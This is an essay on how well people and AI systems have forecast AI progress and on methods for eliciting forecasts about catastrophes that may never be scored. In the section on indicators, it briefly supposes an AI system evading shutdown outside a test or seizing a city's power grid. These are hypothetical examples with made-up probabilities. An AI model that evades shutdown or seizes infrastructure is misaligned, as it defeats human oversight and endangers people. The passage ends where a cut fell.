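By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
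| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, but the experts' forecasts were closer. On climate technology, both groups expected faster progress than occurred, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would explain why the experts did better than the superforecasters on AI and worse on climate.

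Across all 38 questions, the tournament's groups were about equally accurate, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the tournament's 3rd percentile.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average participant to roughly the 84th percentile. But even the median didn't beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. The questions favored the formula, because many were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

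### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025 about the year ahead. Most were readers of its newsletter or followers on X. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something like human extinction. The research group Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the year with the results.

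| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
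| Americans who call technology the top US problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents did well on most benchmarks and worse on events outside the laboratory. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. One event given a 30% chance is weak evidence of poor forecasting, but Epoch AI found in the respondents' written explanations that many had underestimated how much models could help people without expertise. The rating was OpenAI's judgment of its own models, so it isn't direct evidence of whether anyone came to harm.

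Respondents underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave them a starting point of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, so with the right starting point they might have said about $22 billion. That would still have been too low, because revenue grew 4.8 times.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate at predicting the next year as those who expected it later. This is a reason to be cautious about choosing forecasters by their timelines.

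### How to extend a trend

Nobody clearly beat trend extrapolation in the tournament, so it seems sensible to start an AI forecast with the trend. But a fast-moving benchmark doesn't have just one trend. On FrontierMath, for example, the best score was 2% late in 2024 and jumped to 24% when OpenAI announced its o3 model.

Scores can't rise above 100%, so it is better to extrapolate the odds of solving a problem than the percentage. The score of 40.7% at the end of 2025 gives odds of 0.407/0.593, or 0.69. Measured from the score of 24%, the odds grew by a factor of 2.2 in a year, and the same growth in 2026 would bring the score to 60% by the end of that year. Measured from the score of 2%, the odds grew by a factor of 34, and the same growth would bring the score to 96%.

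The actual score was 94% by September 2026, so the second forecast was much more accurate. At the end of 2025, though, either starting point looked defensible. Forecasters who extend a trend should publish the start date they used and show how a different one would change the forecast.

### Forecasts for 2026 and beyond

In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers. They gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd writes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that AI seems to have done this in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date.

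Todd compared groups of forecasters over 18 months and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Much of the evidence comes from LEAP.

| LEAP question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the group averages) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
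| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025, after the AI Digest respondents had forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of that year. These self-selected newsletter readers did much better on this question than a panel of experts and superforecasters who answered months later, but their revenue forecasts were far too low.

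Todd's comparison probably makes forecasters look somewhat too pessimistic because it came out in October. By then, results could have shown that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low, but not that it was too high. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may prove much too high, but its deadline had not yet passed. A fairer tally would include only questions whose deadlines had passed. Even so, timing alone can't explain a gap as large as the one on FrontierMath.

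Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### Company leaders and AI 2027

Todd found that the heads of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd estimated that things they expected within six months took six to 18 months. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports much worse results. Only one of its five settled predictions came true, which was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Company leaders made three of the four failed predictions, all about 2025: that AI would write 90% of code, that AI agents would join the workforce, and that AI would be smarter than any human.

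The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. If a leader says "within six months" and it takes 15 months, the ledger records a miss and Todd counts a small error. Those nine months matter to a ministry setting next year's budget, but make little difference to someone asking whether an ability will arrive this decade. Five predictions is also a very small sample, and the site chose them for being prominent, which favors bold claims.

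The AI 2027 scenario did well for such an aggressive forecast, though how well depends on how the results are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace, based on averages by category, but the median across individual predictions in the same data was 84%. They were grading their own work, although they chose to headline the lower figure. Revenue ran ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

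### Markets and Metaculus

No published study seems to have scored a prediction market, Metaculus, experts and superforecasters on the same AI questions at the same time. The 2022 tournament didn't include a market, and neither does LEAP. Claims that markets are better or worse than experts on AI therefore rely on evidence from other subjects or on comparisons between different questions.

Metaculus analyzed all of its AI questions and reported that its pooled forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. On yes-or-no questions, its Brier score was 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Critics called this close to chance. It is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but it's hard to interpret without knowing how often the answer was yes. If 29% of the questions had ended in yes, someone who said 29% every time would have scored about the same.

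Long-run forecasts on Metaculus also differed from the tournament's. In summer 2022, its users gave a 30% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 9%. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Metaculus attracts people who worry about such risks. Neither forecast can be scored yet, so the gap is not evidence of which group is more accurate.

A proper comparison would be easy to run on short-term questions. Whenever LEAP asks a question that also trades on an exchange, its organizers could record the bid and ask prices on the day each panelist answers, then score the panelists and the market by the same rule.

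### Should experts now be trusted on risk?

The experts' lead on the tournament's four AI questions looks impressive if each one is a separate test. They gave the outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives

$$2.3 \times 3.5 \times 2.2 \times 3.7 \approx 65$$

Someone who had thought the two groups equally reliable would now favor the experts by 65 to 1. But language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and all four results stem from that one surprise. If the four results count as a single test, the evidence favors the experts by closer to 3 to 1, the typical ratio for one result.

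Even the reading of the benchmark results most generous to the experts would less than double the combined extinction forecast, compared with weighting the two groups equally. Equal weights on their forecasts of 3% and 0.38% give 1.7%. Weights of 3 to 1 in the experts' favor give 2.3%, and weights of 65 to 1 give almost 3%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament found no sign that people who predict benchmarks well also predict extinction well. The institute reports that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run risk estimates were all close to zero. With 38 questions and noisy individual scores, the tournament could have missed a weak link, but the result is still evidence against the common assumption that more accurate forecasters must hold one particular view of AI risk.

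One reason for the missing link is that, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found, participants who were very concerned about AI differed from other participants in their long-range predictions but not in their short-range ones. If two people make the same forecasts for events by 2024, the outcomes can't show which of them is right about 2100.

Superforecasters' mistakes about how fast AI would progress also explain little of the gap in extinction forecasts. In a follow-up survey, the organizers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would exist by 2070.

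| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| If such AI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

These medians differ from 0.38% and 3% because they cover only people who answered the follow-up. Some articles compare the superforecasters' 1% with the original 0.38%, which makes the effect of the assumption look smaller than it was. Among those who answered the follow-up, the superforecasters' median more than quadruples, but the experts' median also rises and is still six times as high. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what advanced AI would do once it exists. Superforecasters might worry more about AI that arrives in 2028 than in 2069, so the survey may understate how much they would change their minds today.

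The skeptics can also point out that GDP and employment have hardly changed so far, even though AI abilities advanced much faster than superforecasters expected. This fits the view that a large jump in test scores needn't cause an equally large change in the world. But it is weak evidence about catastrophe, which a few dangerous abilities could cause without affecting GDP first.

Luck is a bigger problem when someone picks the group after the outcomes are known. If twenty commentators each make five predictions by flipping a coin, there is a 47% chance that at least one gets all five right. Todd mentions Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt's forecast may reflect real insight, but hundreds of prominent people made predictions about AI in 2025, and a few were bound to be right. The tournament's experts don't have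 this problem, because the organizers defined the groups before anyone knew the outcomes.

For capability questions over the next year or two, the record justifies giving AI experts more weight than superforecasters and being suspicious of any forecast that assumes a slowdown. It doesn't justify discarding the superforecasters' estimates of catastrophe.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they can answer hundreds of questions much faster than a panel can. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Half of the score comes from dataset questions, about published figures such as stock prices, and half from market questions, which come from sites like Polymarket and Metaculus.

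In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, which projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up. A test of whether the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was as accurate as superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it.

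The institute last collected superforecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so it has to estimate how those forecasters would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that they worked largely alone, without the teamwork that helps superforecasters most. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but both points are fair. The institute planned to collect new superforecasts in the fall of 2026.

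A more serious problem for anyone interested in AI risk is that AI systems can score well on market questions by copying the market price. ForecastBench shows them the current price on these questions, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line*, an analysis of the leaderboard, found that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than the price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. No deep market exists for AI catastrophe, so a system forecasting it would have to rely on its own judgment.

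Metaculus avoids some of these problems by hiding professional forecasters' answers from the bots and having both groups forecast at the same time. It also picks the ten best bots using a separate set of questions, so a bot can't be selected for being lucky on the questions used in the comparison. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season in which Metaculus made the comparison.

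| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fall 2024 | −8.9 |
| Early 2025 | −17.7 |
| Spring 2025 | −20.03 |
| Early 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are differences in logarithmic score multiplied by 100, so zero is a tie. On a yes-or-no question, −20 means that the professionals gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, such as 61% instead of 50%. The summer 2026 gap corresponds to a difference of only about 0.3% in probability and was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). For early 2026, Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 shared questions, which includes a small lead for either group but excludes a gap as large as the previous year's.

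Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine of ten in the previous season. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten, so a buyer would do better to combine only a few systems with good records.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, in August 2026. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville works with one of the competing AI companies, but the leaderboard is public.

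### Where AI forecasters are still weak

Most of these results come from questions that settle within months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the benchmark's settled questions skew toward the shortest horizons, so they fall even further short of 2050 than the geopolitical tournament's questions did.

Policy questions are usually conditional, such as how likely a serious AI incident is if a government requires safety testing. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Until somebody publishes a better test, an AI system's good score on ordinary questions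 is little reason to trust its estimate of what a policy would do.

AI systems, like people, have underestimated AI. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI seems to have solved one in September. This apparent miss was in the same direction as most of the others in this section. However, events with a 5% chance do happen, and some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that forecasters have a special problem with AI.

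Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly, which may help explain errors on AI questions. The advice is sound for wars and elections and probably helps on most questions in these contests, but it has made forecasts about AI benchmarks less accurate. Before relying on an AI system for forecasts about AI, an organization can give it a few dozen AI questions that settled after its training data ends, block its access to later news, and check whether its errors run mostly in one direction.

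## Asking about catastrophes that may never be scored

Suppose an exchange sells a contract for 10 cents that pays $1 if AI causes human extinction by 2100, and a trader thinks the chance is 20%. On paper the contract is worth 20 cents. In practice the trader loses 10 cents if humanity survives and can't collect if it doesn't. Someone who sells the contract keeps 10 cents in every future where money has any use. Traders therefore do better by selling at any price above zero, whatever they believe, and the price tells us nothing about the risk. (The cost of tying up money until 2100 might keep the price above zero, but that isn't information about extinction either.)

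### How each method loses its incentive

Scored forecasts have the same problem. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterward. A bankrupt firm pays nobody, so the forecaster's best answer is 0%. If the firm survives, a forecast of p gets a Brier score of 2p² on the 0 to 2 scale, where lower is better, so p = 0 is best when only that case counts.

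An organizer who can check only some answers can still reward honesty. Paying on a random tenth of the questions divides the expected reward for every possible answer by ten, so forecasters still do best by reporting what they believe. But this works only if the chance of payment doesn't depend on the outcome, and no one can be paid after extinction.

A prize paid in 2100 is too late to motivate anyone, even if the question is about a catastrophe most forecasters would survive, such as one that kills a tenth of humanity. The outcome would also come too late to show a prediction poll whose forecasts deserve more weight. Pooled surveys are less affected because they usually don't reward accuracy, but they also give a busy researcher no reason to spend an afternoon on the answer. A structured panel can still reward good arguments if its judges can recognize them without knowing what happened.

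*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes testing forecasters partly on how well they predict each other's judgments. Several payment schemes use this idea, and all of them can pay forecasters even if the outcome is never known.

### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) split skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. Forecasters who expect the other group to work hard and get close to the truth can expect to earn the most by giving their own best guess at the truth.

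When probabilities are tiny, a payment formula based on squared error gives forecasters little reason to be accurate. Suppose the prize is $100, reduced by $100 times the squared error, and the other group's median is 3%. A forecast of 3% earns $100, and a forecast of 0.38% earns $99.93. Scoring the logarithm of the forecast would fix this, because on a log scale 0.38% is about as far from 3% as 5% is from 40%.

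The main test used 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. They answered ten questions about things like COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices that settled by the end of the month. The researchers split them at random into three groups and told each group it would be scored against the outcomes, against superforecasters' answers, or not at all. The group scored against superforecasters had almost the same median error as the group scored against outcomes (p = 0.40), and both did better than the unscored group by nearly 0.2 standard deviations. On a stricter measure that used people's full ranges, scoring against outcomes worked slightly better.

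Lehmann points out that this differs from the proposed method, in which two similar groups predict each other. The participants were predicting superforecasters, whom they had good reason to trust on short-term questions, but nobody has a comparable reason to trust any group on extinction. Lehmann also reports a more relevant experiment on low-probability events, in which scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

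Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using what only they know. If you have read an important paper that the other group hasn't seen, you score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues answer that large groups miss very little. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the paper, the chance that nobody finds it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. But one reader can't move a median alone, so their answer depends on the finder persuading the rest.

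### Bayesian truth serum

The economist Drazen Prelec proposed a different scheme in 2004. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. Answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted earn a bonus. Someone who chose answer k gets

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

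Here x̄ is the share of people who chose an answer, ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and y is this person's own prediction. The first part rewards the answer and the second rewards the prediction. (Prelec's general version can give the second part a different weight.)

Suppose a panel is asked whether the risk of extinction from AI exceeds 1%. Every member predicts that 25% will say yes, but 40% do. A yes answer scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and a no answer scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. Everyone also loses 0.05 because the prediction was inaccurate, so the totals are 0.42 for yes and −0.28 for no, even though most of the panel said no.

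This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately believes the answer is yes might expect 35% of the panel to agree, but expect the others to predict only 30%. So they expect yes to be more common than predicted, and answering yes to earn a bonus.

The scheme needs a large group and works only with categories, so a panel would have to choose between ranges such as "0.1% to 1%" instead of stating a probability. It also assumes that everyone holds the same view before seeing their own evidence, but Lehmann notes that this is often untrue in real data.

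Most experiments haven't tested the formula itself. They told people that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining why. In one, people asked how much of their pay they would hypothetically donate said 77%, while people who had to donate gave 44%. Telling people that honesty paid lowered the hypothetical answer to 47%. This helped stop people from exaggerating their generosity, but most AI experts who say 3% probably mean it. In a forecasting test on American football games, even participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable did slightly worse than media experts.

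### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that settles on a later participant's forecast:

1. Participants arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and state a probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The last few participants get a flat fee.
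4. Everyone else gets a payment based on whether they moved the forecast closer to the final one.

If the forecast was q before you arrived, you change it to q′ and the final forecast is r, your payment is proportional to

$$r\ln\frac{q'}{q} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-q'}{1-q}$$

Suppose you raise the forecast from 2% to 5% and the organizer multiplies the formula by $1,000. You earn about $7 if the final forecast is 4% and lose about $12 if it is back at 2%.

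The obvious way to game the design is to exaggerate so that later participants follow you. To prevent this, the design places enough people with new evidence between you and the final forecast. The number needed depends on how good their evidence is. By a formula in the paper, 21 later participants are enough to keep your influence on the final forecast below one percentage point if each has an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, about 150 participants are needed. For extinction, an error of one point could be larger than the forecast itself. Keeping your influence below a tenth of a point would take about 260 people with these weaker clues.

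AI forecasters mostly read the same papers, so it may be hard to find 260 independent clues. Srinivasan and colleagues say the most important next step is to test the design on real people.

### Agreeing on a wrong answer

All of these schemes check forecasts against other people's answers, so a group can score well by agreeing on a wrong one. Karger and colleagues give the example of three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, say 100 million after a quick search, or say 500 million after careful modeling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer.

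The proofs show that honesty can be stable, and sometimes that laziness is not, but they need strong assumptions.

| Scheme | What the proof shows | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring, three-person example | Careful work by everyone is the only stable outcome | One person is known to work hard, the prize is large enough, and everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer |
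| Bayesian truth serum | Nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest | A large group with a shared starting view |
| Self-resolving market | The same, and if everyone repeats the same number they earn nothing | Rational, risk-neutral people with a shared starting view and independent evidence, and enough later participants |

The assumption of a shared starting view is hardest to defend for AI risk. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters looked at the same evidence for four months and still disagreed by a factor of eight, with experts at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%. If forecasters were scored on predicting the answers of others in their own group, both groups could get perfect scores by agreeing on those figures.

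In an experiment that Lehmann describes, participants played a simple matching game over many rounds and soon learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than honest ones. A control group that received flat pay reported more honestly. Cheating was unusually easy in this game and honest reporting required no research, so the result may not apply to a one-off panel of experts.

A group of forecasters can be completely honest and still be wrong. In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring with two teams of experienced forecasters, who ranked 13 COVID-19 policies in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83). Their combined median forecast for US deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was about 379,000. They forecast about 110,000 deaths for 2021, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by late September.

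Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such schemes and advises against relying on any of them yet in science, policy or business. Reciprocal scoring has the best evidence and is simple enough to explain, so it seems a reasonable way to pay for effort. The organizer should also ask separately for each person's own probability, so that nobody confuses it with the answer given for reciprocal scoring, as happened with LEAP.

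### Choosing an indicator that settles sooner

Another approach is to find an event that will settle within a few years and would change the long-run forecast. To see how useful an indicator is, estimate how often it would happen in worlds that end in catastrophe (a) and in worlds that don't (b). If the current forecast is p, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{catastrophe}\mid\text{indicator}) = \frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

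The same formula with 1 − a and 1 − b gives the forecast if the indicator doesn't happen. Weighting the size of each change by its probability gives an expected change of 2p(1 − p) times the difference between a and b.

The table starts from a 2% risk and uses made-up values for three indicators.

| Indicator by 2030 | a | b | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
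| An AI system evades shutdown outside a test | 60% | 10% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 2.0 points |
| AI sets a record on a famous benchmark | 95% | 80% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0.6 points |
| An AI system seizes a city's power grid for a month | 5% | 0.01% | 91% | 1.9% | 0.2 points |

The power grid event would be the most alarming, but it almost certainly won't happen, and we would learn little if it didn't. The benchmark record would probably happen either way. An organization that cares mainly about avoiding large surprises might still rank the power grid event above the benchmark record, because measures that give more credit to big shifts reverse their order.

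The Forecasting Research Institute gives two examples of a useful indicator from its adversarial collaboration on AI. In the first, someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. Their forecast would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't, an expected shift of 7.5 percentage points. In the second, someone who puts the risk at 1% considers a different event, also with a 20% chance. Their forecast would rise to 3.37% if it happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't, an expected shift of just under one point. The institute rates such questions as 5% to 10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe will happen. In both examples, the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average to the current one, as they should. If a forecaster's answers don't, the organizer should ask them to revise before using the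 indicator.

### Conditional trees

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk to look for good indicators. They asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that estimate. A conditional tree arranges such events in branches, so that a person can say what they would watch for next if the first event happened.

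The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how each possible answer would change their extinction forecast. The researchers then compared 13 of the questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

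The table gives each question's information value as a share of what knowing the final outcome would provide.

| Question | Source | Information value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's access to money, voting or movement (by 2030) | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning (by 2030) | Interviews | 1.68% |
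| A project to align very advanced AI succeeds | Popular question | 0.28% |
| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test | Popular question | 0.27% |

Even the best question provides only about 6% of the information, and it may not settle until 2050. The best question for 2030 covers events such as AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. It is much more specific and would be easier to settle than a question about whether AI will become "uncontrollable".

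There were only eight raters, and the superforecasters were all relatively skeptical about AI risk. They tended to value questions about concrete harm, while the experts, who were all highly concerned, cared more about advanced capabilities and whether AI had been aligned. A government that wants to learn something whichever side is right should therefore track indicators chosen by both groups. The popular questions were also a fairly weak benchmark, because they weren't meant to predict extinction.

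The ratings describe how people expect to change their minds, and we won't know until 2030 whether they do. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast the extinction question, four of the indicators, and how each indicator would change the extinction forecast. This should at least provide a larger sample. But the indicators can't show who is right about extinction, especially since forecasters' short-run accuracy has so far had no clear link to their long-run views.

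### When a helpful policy looks harmful

Policymakers also want to know how much a law would reduce the risk. A conditional market seems to answer this with two contracts, one priced to estimate the risk if the law passes and the other to estimate the risk if it doesn't. The exchange refunds everyone who traded on the condition that didn't come true. In a decision market, the decision-maker also uses the prices to choose whether to pass the law.

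A law on safety testing may be more likely to pass when AI is already dangerous. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the next generation of AI is hazardous, and that the law would reduce the risk of a major accident either way.

| | Hazardous AI (30%) | Ordinary AI (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Accident risk without the law | 20% | 2% |
| Accident risk with the law | 12% | 1% |

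The law passes in 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of cases, and most of those involve hazardous AI. A perfectly accurate conditional market would therefore say

$$P(\text{accident}\mid\text{passes}) = \frac{0.24 \times 0.12 + 0.14 \times 0.01}{0.38} = 7.9\%$$

$$P(\text{accident}\mid\text{fails}) = \frac{0.06 \times 0.20 + 0.56 \times 0.02}{0.62} = 3.7\%$$

Passing the law in every case would cut the average risk from 7.4% to 4.3%, although the two forecasts make the law seem to double the risk. Both forecasts are correct, but they don't measure the law's effect.

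One fix is to ask, as Karger and colleagues do, what would happen if the government adopted a policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. The answer is then compared with an ordinary forecast that assumes nothing about the policy. Adoption has to be immediate because a law's passage next year would be evidence about what had happened in the meantime. Nobody can observe both futures, so they used reciprocal scoring to decide what to pay forecasters. They also suggest a third forecast that assumes no immediate adoption, since the ordinary forecast already includes some chance that the government will act.

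Another fix is to randomize some decisions. Srinivasan and colleagues note that decision markets need every option to have some chance of being chosen. If a ministry always picks the option with the lower predicted risk, traders in the market for the other option always get their money back, so a wrong price there costs them nothing. The ministry could announce a 10% chance that a coin flip will decide, and settle trades only if the coin is used. In those cases the law would pass equally often whether AI was hazardous or ordinary, and accurate prices would be 4.3% and 7.4%.

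Any given trade would settle only 5% of the time, because the decision would have to be left to the coin and the coin would then have to land on that trade's condition. The market would need much larger stakes to attract the same effort. A parliament is also unlikely to decide a national AI law by coin flip. A regulator with too few inspectors could more plausibly choose at random which companies to audit first, and run markets on the number of incidents at each. This would measure how audits affect ordinary incidents, but it still couldn't produce a useful price for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

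A forecaster can also split the question by any factor that might affect both the law and the accident. In the example, the forecaster would ask about hazardous and ordinary AI separately, then weight the answers by 30% and 70%. Alexander explains that ten yes-or-no factors would create 1,024 combinations, too many for people but manageable for AI forecasters. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works. The answer will be wrong if the list leaves out an important factor.

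The Forecasting Research Institute is testing this kind of forecast in Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real country. The results should show whether AI systems can tell a cause from a coincidence in the game, but that may be much harder in real politics.

### What bond prices say about AI

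Some economists have tried to avoid asking anyone by looking at interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer higher rates to attract money. In a simple version of the theory, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

$$r \approx \rho + x + \gamma g$$

The terms are people's impatience (ρ), the yearly chance of extinction (x), consumption growth (g), and how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer (γ). If impatience is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the rate is about 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30% a year, the rate would be about 31%.

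In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), used inflation-linked bonds and surveys from 89 countries and found that higher growth expectations were associated with higher long-term real rates. They consider stock prices harder to interpret. Faster growth would raise profits but also make investors discount future profits more heavily, and extinction would eliminate profits altogether.

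*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the same reasoning to argue against short timelines. It cited a 30-year real rate of 1.6% in May 2023 and called a one-year rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with human-level AI within 20 years. The 30-year rate is the relevant one because a one-year rate mainly reflects expectations for the next year.

A 3% chance of extinction by 2100, the estimate experts gave in 2022, works out to about 0.04% a year, so by the formula it would add 0.04 percentage points to interest rates. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would add 0.005 points. Ordinary economic news moves rates by much more than the difference, so bond prices can't show which group investors agree with. Even a large rise in rates wouldn't show whether investors expected a boom or a disaster.

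*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It examines US government bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

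Under the simple theory, good news about AI progress should raise rates if investors expect either rapid growth or extinction. Rates fell on average, which implies that a release lowered expected yearly growth by 0.049 points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. If all 30 effects had lasted and added up, expected yearly growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe. Other news could explain some of the fall, though comparisons with other dates suggest it wasn't just chance.

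Other economists explain the fall without pessimism about growth:

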